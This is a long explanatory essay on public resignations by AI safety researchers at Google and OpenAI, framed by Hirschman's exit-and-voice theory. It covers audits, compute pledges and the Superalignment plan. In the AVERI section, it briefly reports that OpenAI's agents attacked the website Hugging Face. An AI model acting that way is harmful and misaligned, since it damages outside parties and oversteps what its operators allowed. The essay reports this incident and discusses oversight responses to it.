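# Public resignations by AI safety researchers: leaving, speaking out and what each achieves

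## Exit, voice and loyalty, and where a public resignation fits

Since 2023, a series of researchers have left Google, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develop the most capable general AI models, and have publicly explained why they left or used their departure to warn about the technology. Many of them had worked on AI safety, the effort to keep such systems from causing serious harm. There is a literature on whether dissatisfied members of an organisation do more good by leaving or by staying to argue, and most of it starts from one short book.

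In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman asked how firms, public services and governments find out that they are getting worse, and what makes them recover. Economists had answered that customers leave, revenue falls, and managers look for the fault. Political scientists had pointed to complaint and protest. Hirschman treated the two as responses open to the same person and asked how using one affects the other.

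Exit means leaving an organisation one is dissatisfied with, as when a parent moves her child to a private school because the teaching at the state school is in decline. Voice is the attempt to change an organisation by objecting, arguing or protesting. The parent uses voice if she writes to the head teacher, stands for the governing board or takes her complaint to the local newspaper. Loyalty is the attachment that makes her put off the move and try another year of meetings first. Hirschman defined voice broadly, to include a quiet word with the management, an appeal over the management's head and a campaign to stir up public opinion. Exit is simpler and needs no argument, but the school learns from it only that something is wrong, whereas a parent who uses voice can explain what the problem is.

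Exit and voice interfere with each other because the people who would complain best often leave first. Suppose one family would pay $300 a year to undo the decline in teaching and another would pay $3,000, and a private school of the old standard costs $2,000 a year more. Only the second family moves. A price rise drives off customers who barely thought the product worth buying, and they are unlikely to be the firm's best critics. A fall in quality acts like a price rise that is largest for the customers who care most about quality, so they leave first wherever a better but more expensive alternative exists. The school has lost the parent who would have noticed the poor reading lessons and complained to the head. If taxes fund the school, her leaving doesn't hurt its finances either. Hirschman had seen this pattern in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries.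 The shippers with the strongest reasons to fight for better trains had switched to the roads, and the state covered the railways' deficit.

Yet voice also needs exit. A head teacher listens more closely to a parent who could plainly move her child to another school, even if she never mentions it. But that option also tempts people to leave without complaining, and Hirschman thought that a good deal depended on the balance. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* puts this into game theory. The member loses something by leaving, and the leadership can keep her by choosing a policy she likes better, so both sides can gain if she stays. Voice, in the model, is a capacity to take part in setting policy, which takes effort to acquire and gives members a share of that gain. A member whose departure would not trouble the leadership therefore has little to bargain with.

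The threat of exit can also lose its force when departures offset one another. Hirschman's essay *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980, first printed in 1974) recalls a case from his book of the same main title, in which dissatisfied customers circulate among equally unsatisfactory suppliers. Each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none learns that anything is wrong. The same may happen when AI researchers move from one frontier AI company (a company that trains the most capable general models) to a rival. People who cannot exit sometimes still have influence. The essay points to the American party activists who secured the presidential nominations of Barry Goldwater in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972. They were far from the political centre and had no other party to go to, and they put their energy into voice.

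Loyalty matters because voice is slow, and loyalty keeps critics in the organisation long enough to use it. A complaint has to reach someone, allies have to gather, and management has to change its mind, none of which happens if every critic leaves at the first disappointment. Hirschman's loyal member stays because she expects that she or someone else will be able to put things right, not out of blind faith, and she may well leave if that expectation fails. He also knew that organisations cultivate loyalty for worse reasons, to discourage both exit and voice.

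### When leaving does not end the harm

People who leave an organisation that produces a public good or a public evil still live with what it produces. Economists call something a public good if everyone in a community consumes it whether or not they have chosen to, as with national defence or clean air. Hirschman added public evils, which are harms with the same property. A shopper who changes her brand of washing powder need never think about the old one again, but a parent who moves her child to a private school still lives in a town where badly taught children grow up, vote and look for work.

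A member who would suffer from an organisation's decline even after leaving cannot escape it by resigning. If she also believes that her departure would make the organisation worse, she has a reason to stay even if she feels no affection for it. If she leaves anyway, she has good reason to keep objecting. Hirschman concluded that the real choice is between voice from inside and voice from outside, and that it depends on when a person can fight a mistaken policy more effectively from outside. Here, inside voice means objecting, in private or in public, while still employed by the organisation. Outside voice means criticising the organisation after leaving, while still caring what it does.

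An AI catastrophe fits this case closely. A researcher who fears that her company will build systems that escape human control and kill vast numbers of people cannot avoid that outcome by resigning. It would reach her in retirement, at a university or at a competitor. If her job is to make the systems safer, she may also believe that the company will be more dangerous without her, and then both of Hirschman's conditions hold.

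How well the school comparison fits depends on her beliefs, however. A colleague who thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely is more like the buyer of washing powder, and may simply take a better job. The comparison also leaves out that a researcher who stays, unlike a parent who keeps her child in a poor school, helps to make things worse, at least if her work makes the company's models more useful and so speeds up the development she fears. When she leaves, she withdraws her labour as well as her influence. How much this matters depends on how easily the company can replace her and on what she does there.

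Hirschman's 1974 essay gives further reasons to expect voice in cases like these. He had originally treated voice as something people try to avoid because it takes time and effort. The protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 persuaded him that people can find it rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. For example, customers stop buying a food whose taste declines but protest about one that endangers health. He also expected voice where producers do not yet know how to supply what people want, as with day care for small children, where demand had grown faster than knowledge of how to provide it. Such producers learn more from a detailed complaint than from a silent departure. AI safety fits this description rather well, because nobody yet has an established method for making very capable systems safe.

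### The officials who did not resign over Vietnam

A government adviser is more like an AI researcher than a parent is, because the adviser helps make the policy he dislikes. Near the end of his 1970 book, Hirschman discussed the officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War, and was struck by how few had resigned in open protest.

Part of his explanation was that an administration tames its doubters. He drew on an account by James C. Thomson, who had worked on East Asian policy in the government at the time. The inner circle gives the sceptic a recognised role as the man who speaks against the bombing. He states his objections at each meeting, which eases his conscience and lets the others feel that they have heard the opposing case. Since they know what he will say, they can discount it in advance. He still has a voice, but by agreeing to dissent as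 a member of the team he has given up his strongest weapon, the threat of exit by resigning in protest, which gave that voice its force.

The sceptic has his own reason for staying: the worse a policy gets, the more it needs someone inside to restrain it. Hirschman suspected that this was often a cover for enjoying being near power, but he did not dismiss it. When a government can inflict evils on the scale of a nuclear war, he allowed, it is useful to have some people with doubts still in the room on the day of the crisis, even if they have been spineless until then, provided that they stand up for their views that day. The argument is a weak guide to conduct because an official cannot use it to tell when that day has come. Hirschman thought that the United States suffered from too much of this patience. In the 1974 essay he repeated that exit from the government had fallen into "excessive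 disuse", though he had noticed a few interesting exits since the book came out. In his view, a respected member who walks out can deliver a shock that further argument inside cannot.

An AI company may well tolerate a known internal critic because she is harmless, and a safety researcher may well be the person who matters when a dangerous model is close to release. The theory of exit, voice and loyalty doesn't establish which is true of a given person, but it does suggest she might ask herself whether her objections have ever changed a decision and whether anyone in charge would mind if she left.

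### East Germany and the revision of 1993

Hirschman, who was Jewish, fled Germany as a teenager in 1933, after Hitler took power. He later said of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that "the true origin of the book may be a carefully repressed sense of guilt" (quoted in Heins 2020), because the young had emigrated and left a weakened Jewish community behind. He added that the guilt made little intellectual sense, since nobody could have used voice effectively by then, whether they stayed or left.

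Events in East Germany led Hirschman to change his theory. In 1970 he had mostly treated exit and voice as rivals, so that discontent expressed through one was lost to the other. For most of its forty years, East Germany seemed to fit this view. Its critics went west, or the government pushed them there, and few remained to organise a protest. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) recounts how mass flight and mass demonstrations then grew together in 1989 and brought down the regime.

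Departures started the protest in more than one way. Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, and East Germans poured through it, while others crowded into West German embassies. So many people fled that leaving became a public matter. The government's failure to stop them showed that it was weaker than people had supposed, which made them less afraid to disobey it in other ways. The departures also alarmed citizens who had never thought of going, some of them loyal to the state, who now asked in public why so many wanted to leave. In Leipzig, some demonstrators shouted that they wanted out, and others answered that they were staying. The *Tageszeitung*, a Berlin newspaper, reported in September that the two groups had marched separately. Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 explained that the slogan about staying meant both "we are staying although we don't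 like it" and "you won't get rid of us".

Hirschman credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who had watched the events at close range, with pointing out that they contradicted the model. Hirschman's 1974 essay had already conceded that the freedom to leave does not always restrain voice. Researchers have continued to test these ideas on the East German case. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, used it to develop a theory of how exit and voice together affect collective action.

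One revolution is weak evidence about companies, and parts of the East German sequence do not apply to them. Hundreds of thousands of people left East Germany in 1989, whereas safety researchers leave a company one or two at a time. A company also does not look weak because it cannot stop people from leaving. The alarm among those who stayed loyal might carry over, however. A single departure could cause it if colleagues trusted the person who left and saw the departure as a judgement on the company rather than a change of job.

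### Objections to the scheme

The most common objection is that exit and voice were never alternatives, since people can do both. Hirschman came to agree, writing in a dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (2008), that the two "are not mutually exclusive responses". His 1970 chapter on public evils had already implied this, because outside voice is what a person has after exit. A public resignation statement (a post, letter, essay or interview in which a leaver gives reasons or warnings for anyone to read) combines the two, ending inside voice and beginning outside voice, often on the same day. There is still a trade-off, which depends on how much a person loses by giving up inside voice and how much they gain from outside voice, and the answer may differ from one person to the next.

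Critics have also complained that the scheme leaves out people who do nothing. Students of employment later added neglect, where a worker stays, says nothing and lets the work slide, and some of them write of toleration, where the worker sees the problem and puts up with it. They also note that loyalty can produce silence instead of voice, because managers may treat an employee who objects as disloyal. Hirschman's defenders can reply that he was writing about how organisations recover, and that neither neglect nor toleration gives managers anything to act on. He also recognised that a loyal member may suffer in silence, trusting that things will improve. The defenders' reply is fair for schools and railways, but the objection keeps some force for AI companies. Researchers who quietly disagree leave no public trace, whether they stay or leave without a word, so a list of public resignations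 includes only the people who chose to speak and cannot show how common their worries were.

The objection most relevant to resignations concerns power. Hirschman wrote mainly about customers, who can leave easily and know what leaving will achieve, but can't be sure that complaining will work. For an employee it is nearer the reverse, since she knows what staying is like and would give up pay and colleagues for something she knows less well. In his 1974 essay, Hirschman admits that he had taken "the costlessness of exit too much for granted", though he was thinking mainly of firms that depend on a particular supplier. His mechanisms still operate when leaving requires a large sacrifice, but they work more slowly, and the size of the sacrifice also becomes informative.

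### Comparing one departure with another

What a resignation can achieve depends partly on the leaver's role, which determines how much internal voice the company loses. The head of a safety team can raise objections in decision-making meetings, and a junior researcher usually has less influence. The role also determines what the leaver can know. Someone who has seen internal test results can report things that no outside critic can, while someone who worked on an unrelated product can offer only an opinion, though it may be a good one.

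A researcher who resigns publicly may give up salary, vested equity (company shares or units she has already earned under her pay agreement) or the chance of working in the field again. Readers may believe her more readily because of that sacrifice, an idea economists have developed in the theory of signalling. But her gains offset some of what she gives up. If voice can be its own reward, as Hirschman came to think, then a statement that brings its author attention or a new post as a critic involves less sacrifice than it might appear.

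Voice matters because it carries information, and a specific statement carries more. A board of directors or a legislator learns hardly more from "The world is in danger" than from a silent departure. An objection to a named decision, with a date and an account of what the company should have done instead, gives them something to check and act on. It may also expose the writer to more trouble, particularly if she has signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which she promises not to criticise her former employer.

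The effects of a resignation are the hardest part to establish. Hirschman judged exit and voice by whether the organisation recovered, and the equivalent for an AI company would be a reversed decision, a new safeguard or a change in its contracts. A resignation can also contribute to a new law or prompt colleagues to speak out. But companies change their policies for many reasons, and a change that follows a resignation might have happened anyway. The link is most convincing when the person who left had asked for that change and the company had refused it until then.

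## Hinton in 2023 and Brundage in 2024: leaving in order to speak freely

Some researchers have left AI companies because they thought they could speak about AI in general better from outside. They did not ask the companies to change anything. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023, is the best-known example. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, explained the reasoning in more detail. Neither accused his employer of wrongdoing.

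### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton had worked for half a century on neural networks, the technique behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for that work. He joined Google in 2013 and rose to vice president and engineering fellow, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By the spring of 2023 he was 75, and journalists routinely called him the "godfather of AI".

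*'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023) broke the news of Hinton's resignation in the New York Times on 1 May. Hinton had given notice in April and had spoken by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, but would not discuss the call. He had signed neither of two open letters about AI that spring, one of which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He told Metz he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit.

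Hinton corrected the article on Twitter the same day, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023). He thought Metz had implied that he left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had actually left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly".

Hinton expected a flood of convincing fake images that would leave people unable to tell what was real, then job losses, and eventually systems that write their own code without human intervention and might get rid of humanity. He also worried about misuse by "bad actors". He had once thought that machines cleverer than people were decades away, but the speed of recent progress had changed his mind. When people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer,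 who led the effort to build the atomic bomb, and say that if you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. By 2023 he had stopped giving that answer. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it.

Hinton's departure fits Hirschman's idea of exit only loosely, because he professed no dissatisfaction with Google. He objected to the direction of the whole industry, which no single employer could have corrected. While he was a Google vice president, the public would have heard any warning from him as a comment on Google's products, and he would have had to consider the effect on the company whenever he spoke. He left much more to gain a voice than to protest. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had no specific charge to answer and replied that the company was committed to a responsible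 approach. Hinton also told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about Google, and that people would find them more credible if he no longer worked there, so his departure may even have helped the company's reputation.

Hinton gave up rather little by resigning. He told the BBC that at 75 it was time to retire anyway, so he lost a salary he would probably not have drawn for much longer, and no company could damage his career. Resigning at the end of a career is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. His remarks about his own work are better evidence, since a scientist whose reputation rests on neural networks has little to gain by saying that he partly regrets them. The warnings may have made his life's work look more important and brought him a larger audience, but he was already famous and could have retired comfortably with the credit for making chatbots possible.

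Hinton's audience grew after he left Google. At the end of May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2024 he endorsed an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to warn the public. He won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics that October and used the attention to repeat his concerns. A year later he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, and in 2026 he took his warnings to the US Congress. These appeals rely much more on his standing as a scientist than on anything he saw inside Google, so they have not become outdated as his knowledge of the company has.

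### Brundage leaves OpenAI

Brundage was less famous than Hinton, and his work depended more on his position. He had spent over six years at OpenAI, first as a researcher on its policy team, then as head of policy research and finally as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He advised OpenAI's executives and board on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. His teams had started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and had driven the work on its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them.

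In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. One was that he lacked the time and freedom to publish on everything he thought important, because OpenAI had become so prominent that people reviewed its output from many angles. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but for him they had "become too much".

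He also wanted to be less biased and to look less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about people one works with every day, and that the public is right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. This mattered most for his message that AI was improving quickly and governments needed to hurry. People often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from a company, because warning how powerful its next product will be also advertises it.

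Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and he believed he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

Brundage's bluntest claim in the essay was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He warned that companies cut corners on safety but noted that he did not mean OpenAI in particular. He thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, among others, for commenting on drafts. He recommended working at OpenAI to most people who had the chance and urged those who stayed to raise concerns inside the company, as Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reported.

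Brundage thought that policy research would benefit from moving outside AI companies more often than safety and security work would. The distinction makes sense, since a policy researcher can do much of the work from public documents, whereas someone who tests unreleased models needs access to them. Brundage expected to lose some information about the newest systems, but judged that public information was enough to justify urgency.

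People who resign do not always give all their reasons, and a friendly statement preserves future opportunities. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, pointed out that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years while hiring senior policy people above and around him. The company was also moving his economic researchers to its new chief economist, and Meyer suggested that this could have been what finally prompted him to leave. Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's questions, and Brundage's essay neither supports nor rules out this theory. Meyer also recalled that Altman had berated Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. An employee who read about that episode could reasonably conclude that there were limits on what they could publish while working there.

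OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left and moved its remaining staff to other teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him on frontier policy, resigned soon afterwards. She told colleagues that, after his departure and the end of the team, she believed she could pursue safe and beneficial AGI more effectively elsewhere.

### The auditing institute

Brundage went on to co-found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched publicly in January 2026. It promotes outside audits of frontier AI companies, on the principle that companies should not assess their own work. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Brundage told Kahn he had learned at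 OpenAI that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules". He planned for AVERI to work out what good audits require, run pilots and press for policies that create demand for audits, but not to become an auditor itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan in which an auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims, using secure access to unpublished information, and assess its practices against agreed standards. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects its secrets and makes safety decisions, because a company could release a well-behaved model while running a riskier one internally. The plan has four levels of assurance. The first resembles the limited outside testing that companies already buy, and the fourth would be reliable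 enough to support an international treaty.

AVERI's clearest political success by late 2026 was in Illinois, where it endorsed SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It is hard to say how much AVERI's endorsement contributed, since Illinois modelled much of the law on earlier ones in California and New York, though the audit requirement was new.

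The institute also ran a pilot in August 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a double-blind design in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not tune the model to answer them. The pilot showed that such a test is feasible, but AVERI published no score, so it did not show how safe the model is.

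Brundage's independence after leaving OpenAI was a matter of degree. OpenAI had offered him funding, early access to models and usage credits, with no right to review his work before publication. He was grateful but hesitated, because accepting might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab as companies that had offered AVERI credits. No single donor supplies most of AVERI's money, but the donors include a company that insures AI and stands to benefit if auditing spreads. Some donors are current employees of frontier AI companies, who can support people speaking from outside without resigning themselves.

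Critics doubt that audits will restrain companies even if they become universal. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more lenient agency. Brundage's answer is to copy the board that the United States created to inspect financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Such a body could fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. This is a reasonable answer, but a legislature would have to create the body, and Illinois has so far required audits without showing that it can police the auditors.

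OpenAI admitted outside assessors from four organisations in November 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who say the assessors get less than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI restricts which employees they may speak to freely. Altman made his promise after OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face and after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Those events may explain the scheme better than the work of Brundage, who had left OpenAI two years earlier to campaign for something like it. Brundage had told Kahn that he hoped to see auditing in place before a crisis.

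### Adler and the race between companies

Steven Adler, who had commented on a draft of Brundage's essay, left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 after four years of leading safety work on product launches and longer-term risks. He announced his departure on X in late January 2025. BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* notes that his post coincided with a market fall over the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him calling a race to AGI "a very risky gamble". He said that no company had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers and users intend, and that even a careful company would have to keep up with rivals that cut corners. He spoke fondly of his time at OpenAI, but his criticism has since become more pointed. In April 2025 he joined other former employees in a court brief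 against OpenAI's plan to loosen its nonprofit's control over the business. That October he argued in the New York Times that before allowing erotic content, the company should publish evidence for its claim to have reduced harm to vulnerable users. He also writes a newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, and is a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Whether they had to leave to be heard

Hinton and Brundage both believed that their jobs limited what they could usefully say, and their earlier statements give a rough test of that. In March 2023, while still at Google, Hinton told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. The remarks attracted some notice. Five weeks later, having just resigned, he expressed much the same fear at greater length, and news organisations around the world reported it. The Associated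 Press's *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) reported that warnings about AI had become common but that insiders' warnings were drawing particular attention. Hinton was an insider on both occasions, so his warning probably became news because he had resigned and carried authority because of his career.

Working for a frontier AI company, or even running one, also did not prevent people from giving a general warning. In May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the same statement on extinction as Hinton without having to resign. Anyone could suspect them of advertising, which was Brundage's worry about hype.

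Brundage had also been able to put forward his main proposal while at OpenAI. He traces AVERI's vision partly to a 2020 paper in which he and many co-authors recommended third-party audits of AI developers. Leaving gave him time to campaign for the idea and let him support a law that would bind OpenAI without being suspected of speaking for the company. He could also criticise OpenAI by name, which he would probably not have done publicly as an employee. In March 2025 he accused it of rewriting the history of GPT-2, an early language model that it had released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI had described that caution as out of step with its present approach. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that the caution had been entirely consistent with that approach, and that it was dangerous to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent harm before acting.

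Events in 2026 suggest that the limits depend on what an employee wants to say. Employees of several AI companies signed an open letter that year asking governments to "pace" frontier development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responds to the letter with a long list of proposals. The signatories spoke as insiders about a whole industry, and signing as a group gave them some protection. Sharing details is more dangerous. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. Zvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but colleagues will have noticed them. An employee can say in public that AI is dangerous, and probably that governments should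 act, but one who wants to criticise her own company in detail may well have to choose between doing so and keeping her job.

Hinton and Brundage both left in order to speak freely, but, at least at first, they said almost nothing against their former employers.

### Leaving without a complaint

One objection to leaving this way is that it puts no pressure on the employer. Even a silent departure can hint at a problem, but Hinton said publicly that Google had behaved well. OpenAI's spokesperson was "excited" to follow Brundage's work, and the company offered to help fund it, which suggests that his departure did not worry its managers. There is no public sign that either company changed a policy in response.

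When a departing researcher makes no complaint, observers may supply one. Obsolete's *End of an Era* took Brundage's departure as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead, and Meyer placed it in a series of exits connected with the company's changing attitude to safety. But a company can easily dismiss an accusation that the researcher himself has not made, and outsiders may guess his motives wrongly.

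A better reply is that the pressure should fall on the whole industry. If Adler is right that competition forces even careful companies to hurry, shaming one of them achieves little and may help a less careful rival. The remedy is a rule that binds them all, and someone who has not fallen out with any of them may be well placed to ask for it. Google took part in AVERI's pilot, which it might not have done with someone who had denounced the industry. But this reply assumes that companies behave badly because of their situation. If particular leaders' choices are to blame, a courteous exit spares them public criticism, and a critic who later needs their cooperation has a reason to keep sparing them.

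The objection is most serious when someone leaves knowing of a specific failing and does not disclose it. Nothing public suggests that Hinton knew of one at Google. Brundage told OpenAI's executives and board where he thought the gaps were, but he did not list them in his essay, so nobody outside the company can check whether it has closed them.

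## Leike and Sutskever in May 2024: one public criticism and one silence

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the same team at OpenAI and left the company in the same week of May 2024. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, praised OpenAI's leaders when he left. Leike, the head of alignment, accused them of putting products ahead of safety. Their departures allow a comparison between speaking out and keeping quiet, but only a rough one, because Sutskever had voted six months earlier to dismiss the chief executive, who was soon reinstated.

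### The Superalignment team and its computing power

Leike and Sutskever announced their Superalignment team in July 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and they admitted that nobody had a way to control it. Developers mostly aligned chatbots by having people rate the answers and training the models to give answers like the ones people preferred. Leike and Sutskever argued that this would stop working once systems became much cleverer than the people rating them.

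Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as capable as a human one, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do much of the remaining research. The team would first have to train the system on tasks that people cannot easily judge, partly by using other AI systems to help judge them. The team would also have to search the system's behaviour and inner workings for problems, and deliberately train some models to misbehave to find out whether its tests caught them. The team gave itself four years.

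Automating research takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike backed the promise at the time, writing on Twitter that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI's pledge was looser than it sounded. It covered a share of the compute "secured to date", meaning by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company acquired more. If the total grew tenfold, the promised 20% would be only 2% of it. OpenAI also pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence and called the new team its "chief" bet on that problem, so it could have counted other teams' work toward the pledge. It published no schedule for providing the compute.

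Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20%. The team received far less through the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When it asked for more chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

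On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, since more than three years remained. The refusals are better evidence that its leaders did not treat the promise as binding, because they turned down requests from a team already far below the figure. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or equity. They agreed on the main point but not on when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, which would suggest that the team suffered because of Sutskever's part in it. Another said the shortage had been there from the start, in which case the company had probably never made the work a high priority.

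### What Leike wrote

Leike's resignation became public within hours of Sutskever's, on 14 May, and he explained it on X on 17 May. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote him as saying he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its "core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. Hirschman would expect this of a loyal member, who tries voice first and leaves when it fails. Outsiders cannot check what Leike said in meetings or how the others answered. Fast Company Middle East notes that his name was missing from the letter in which many employees threatened to quit over Altman's removal. That fits a long-standing disagreement, though he may have had other reasons for not signing.

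Leike next complained about resources. He wrote that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute, and that its research had become harder and harder to do. He did not mention the 20% promise, but his claim about resources was the easiest to check, and five of Kahn's sources supported it four days later.

Leike also thought that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reproduces his list, which included security, monitoring, preparedness, alignment and the effects of AI on society. He was concerned that the company was not on course to get these right. He did not say how much effort would be enough, but readers could compare the worries on his list with later events.

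Leike's last charge, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", was the one that made the headlines. It was also his vaguest, because he named no product, skipped test or decision he would have made differently. OpenAI had announced a new model, GPT-4o, earlier that week, and many readers probably thought of it, but Leike did not accuse the company of rushing it. A director who wanted to act on the charge would have had to ask him for details.

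Leike finished by asking OpenAI's employees to act with the seriousness their work called for. He told them that they could make the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them, but he did not ask them to follow him out. He may have hoped that his exit would strengthen the voice of those who stayed, as the departures of East Germans did by alarming their loyal neighbours, but he made his appeal openly. This was a risk, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened the vested equity of leavers who criticised the company.

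### Sutskever's farewell and the vote he had lost

Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's progress had been "nothing short of miraculous" and that he was confident it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. According to Fortune (2024), he endorsed Altman, Murati, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his own successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally and that he would describe it later.

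Sutskever's farewell sounded contented, but he had earlier used a stronger means of internal dissent than anyone else in these cases had. As a member of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, he voted in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, and the board chose him to deliver the news. After the staff revolted, he wrote that he deeply regretted his part. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said that he played no role in directing the Superalignment team after that. In practice, he had left six months before his official departure in May 2024.

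Sutskever said more in October 2025, when a court required him to testify in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. He said that before the vote he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of undermining his executives. Much of its evidence had come from Murati. The memo is hard to reconcile with the confidence in Altman that Sutskever expressed in May 2024. His farewell does not show whether he had changed his mind, thought that Altman treated colleagues badly but would still build safe systems, or was being polite to a company in which he had a large stake.

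His vote also hurt the team. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on it had enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments about compute. Sutskever's standing had made the team effective when it argued internally, and he lost that standing in a dispute about who should run the company. Leike then spent six months asking for resources without his most powerful ally.

Sutskever's departure became a story about safety despite his silence. In November 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen had asked what Sutskever had seen, and the question became a popular joke because Sutskever did not answer it. When he left, commentators interpreted his exit in light of Leike's. Lawfare, citing Leike's words, took the end of the team after both men left as a sign that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's account thus came to represent both men's views, although Sutskever had publicly said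 the opposite.

### OpenAI's reply, and what was already under way

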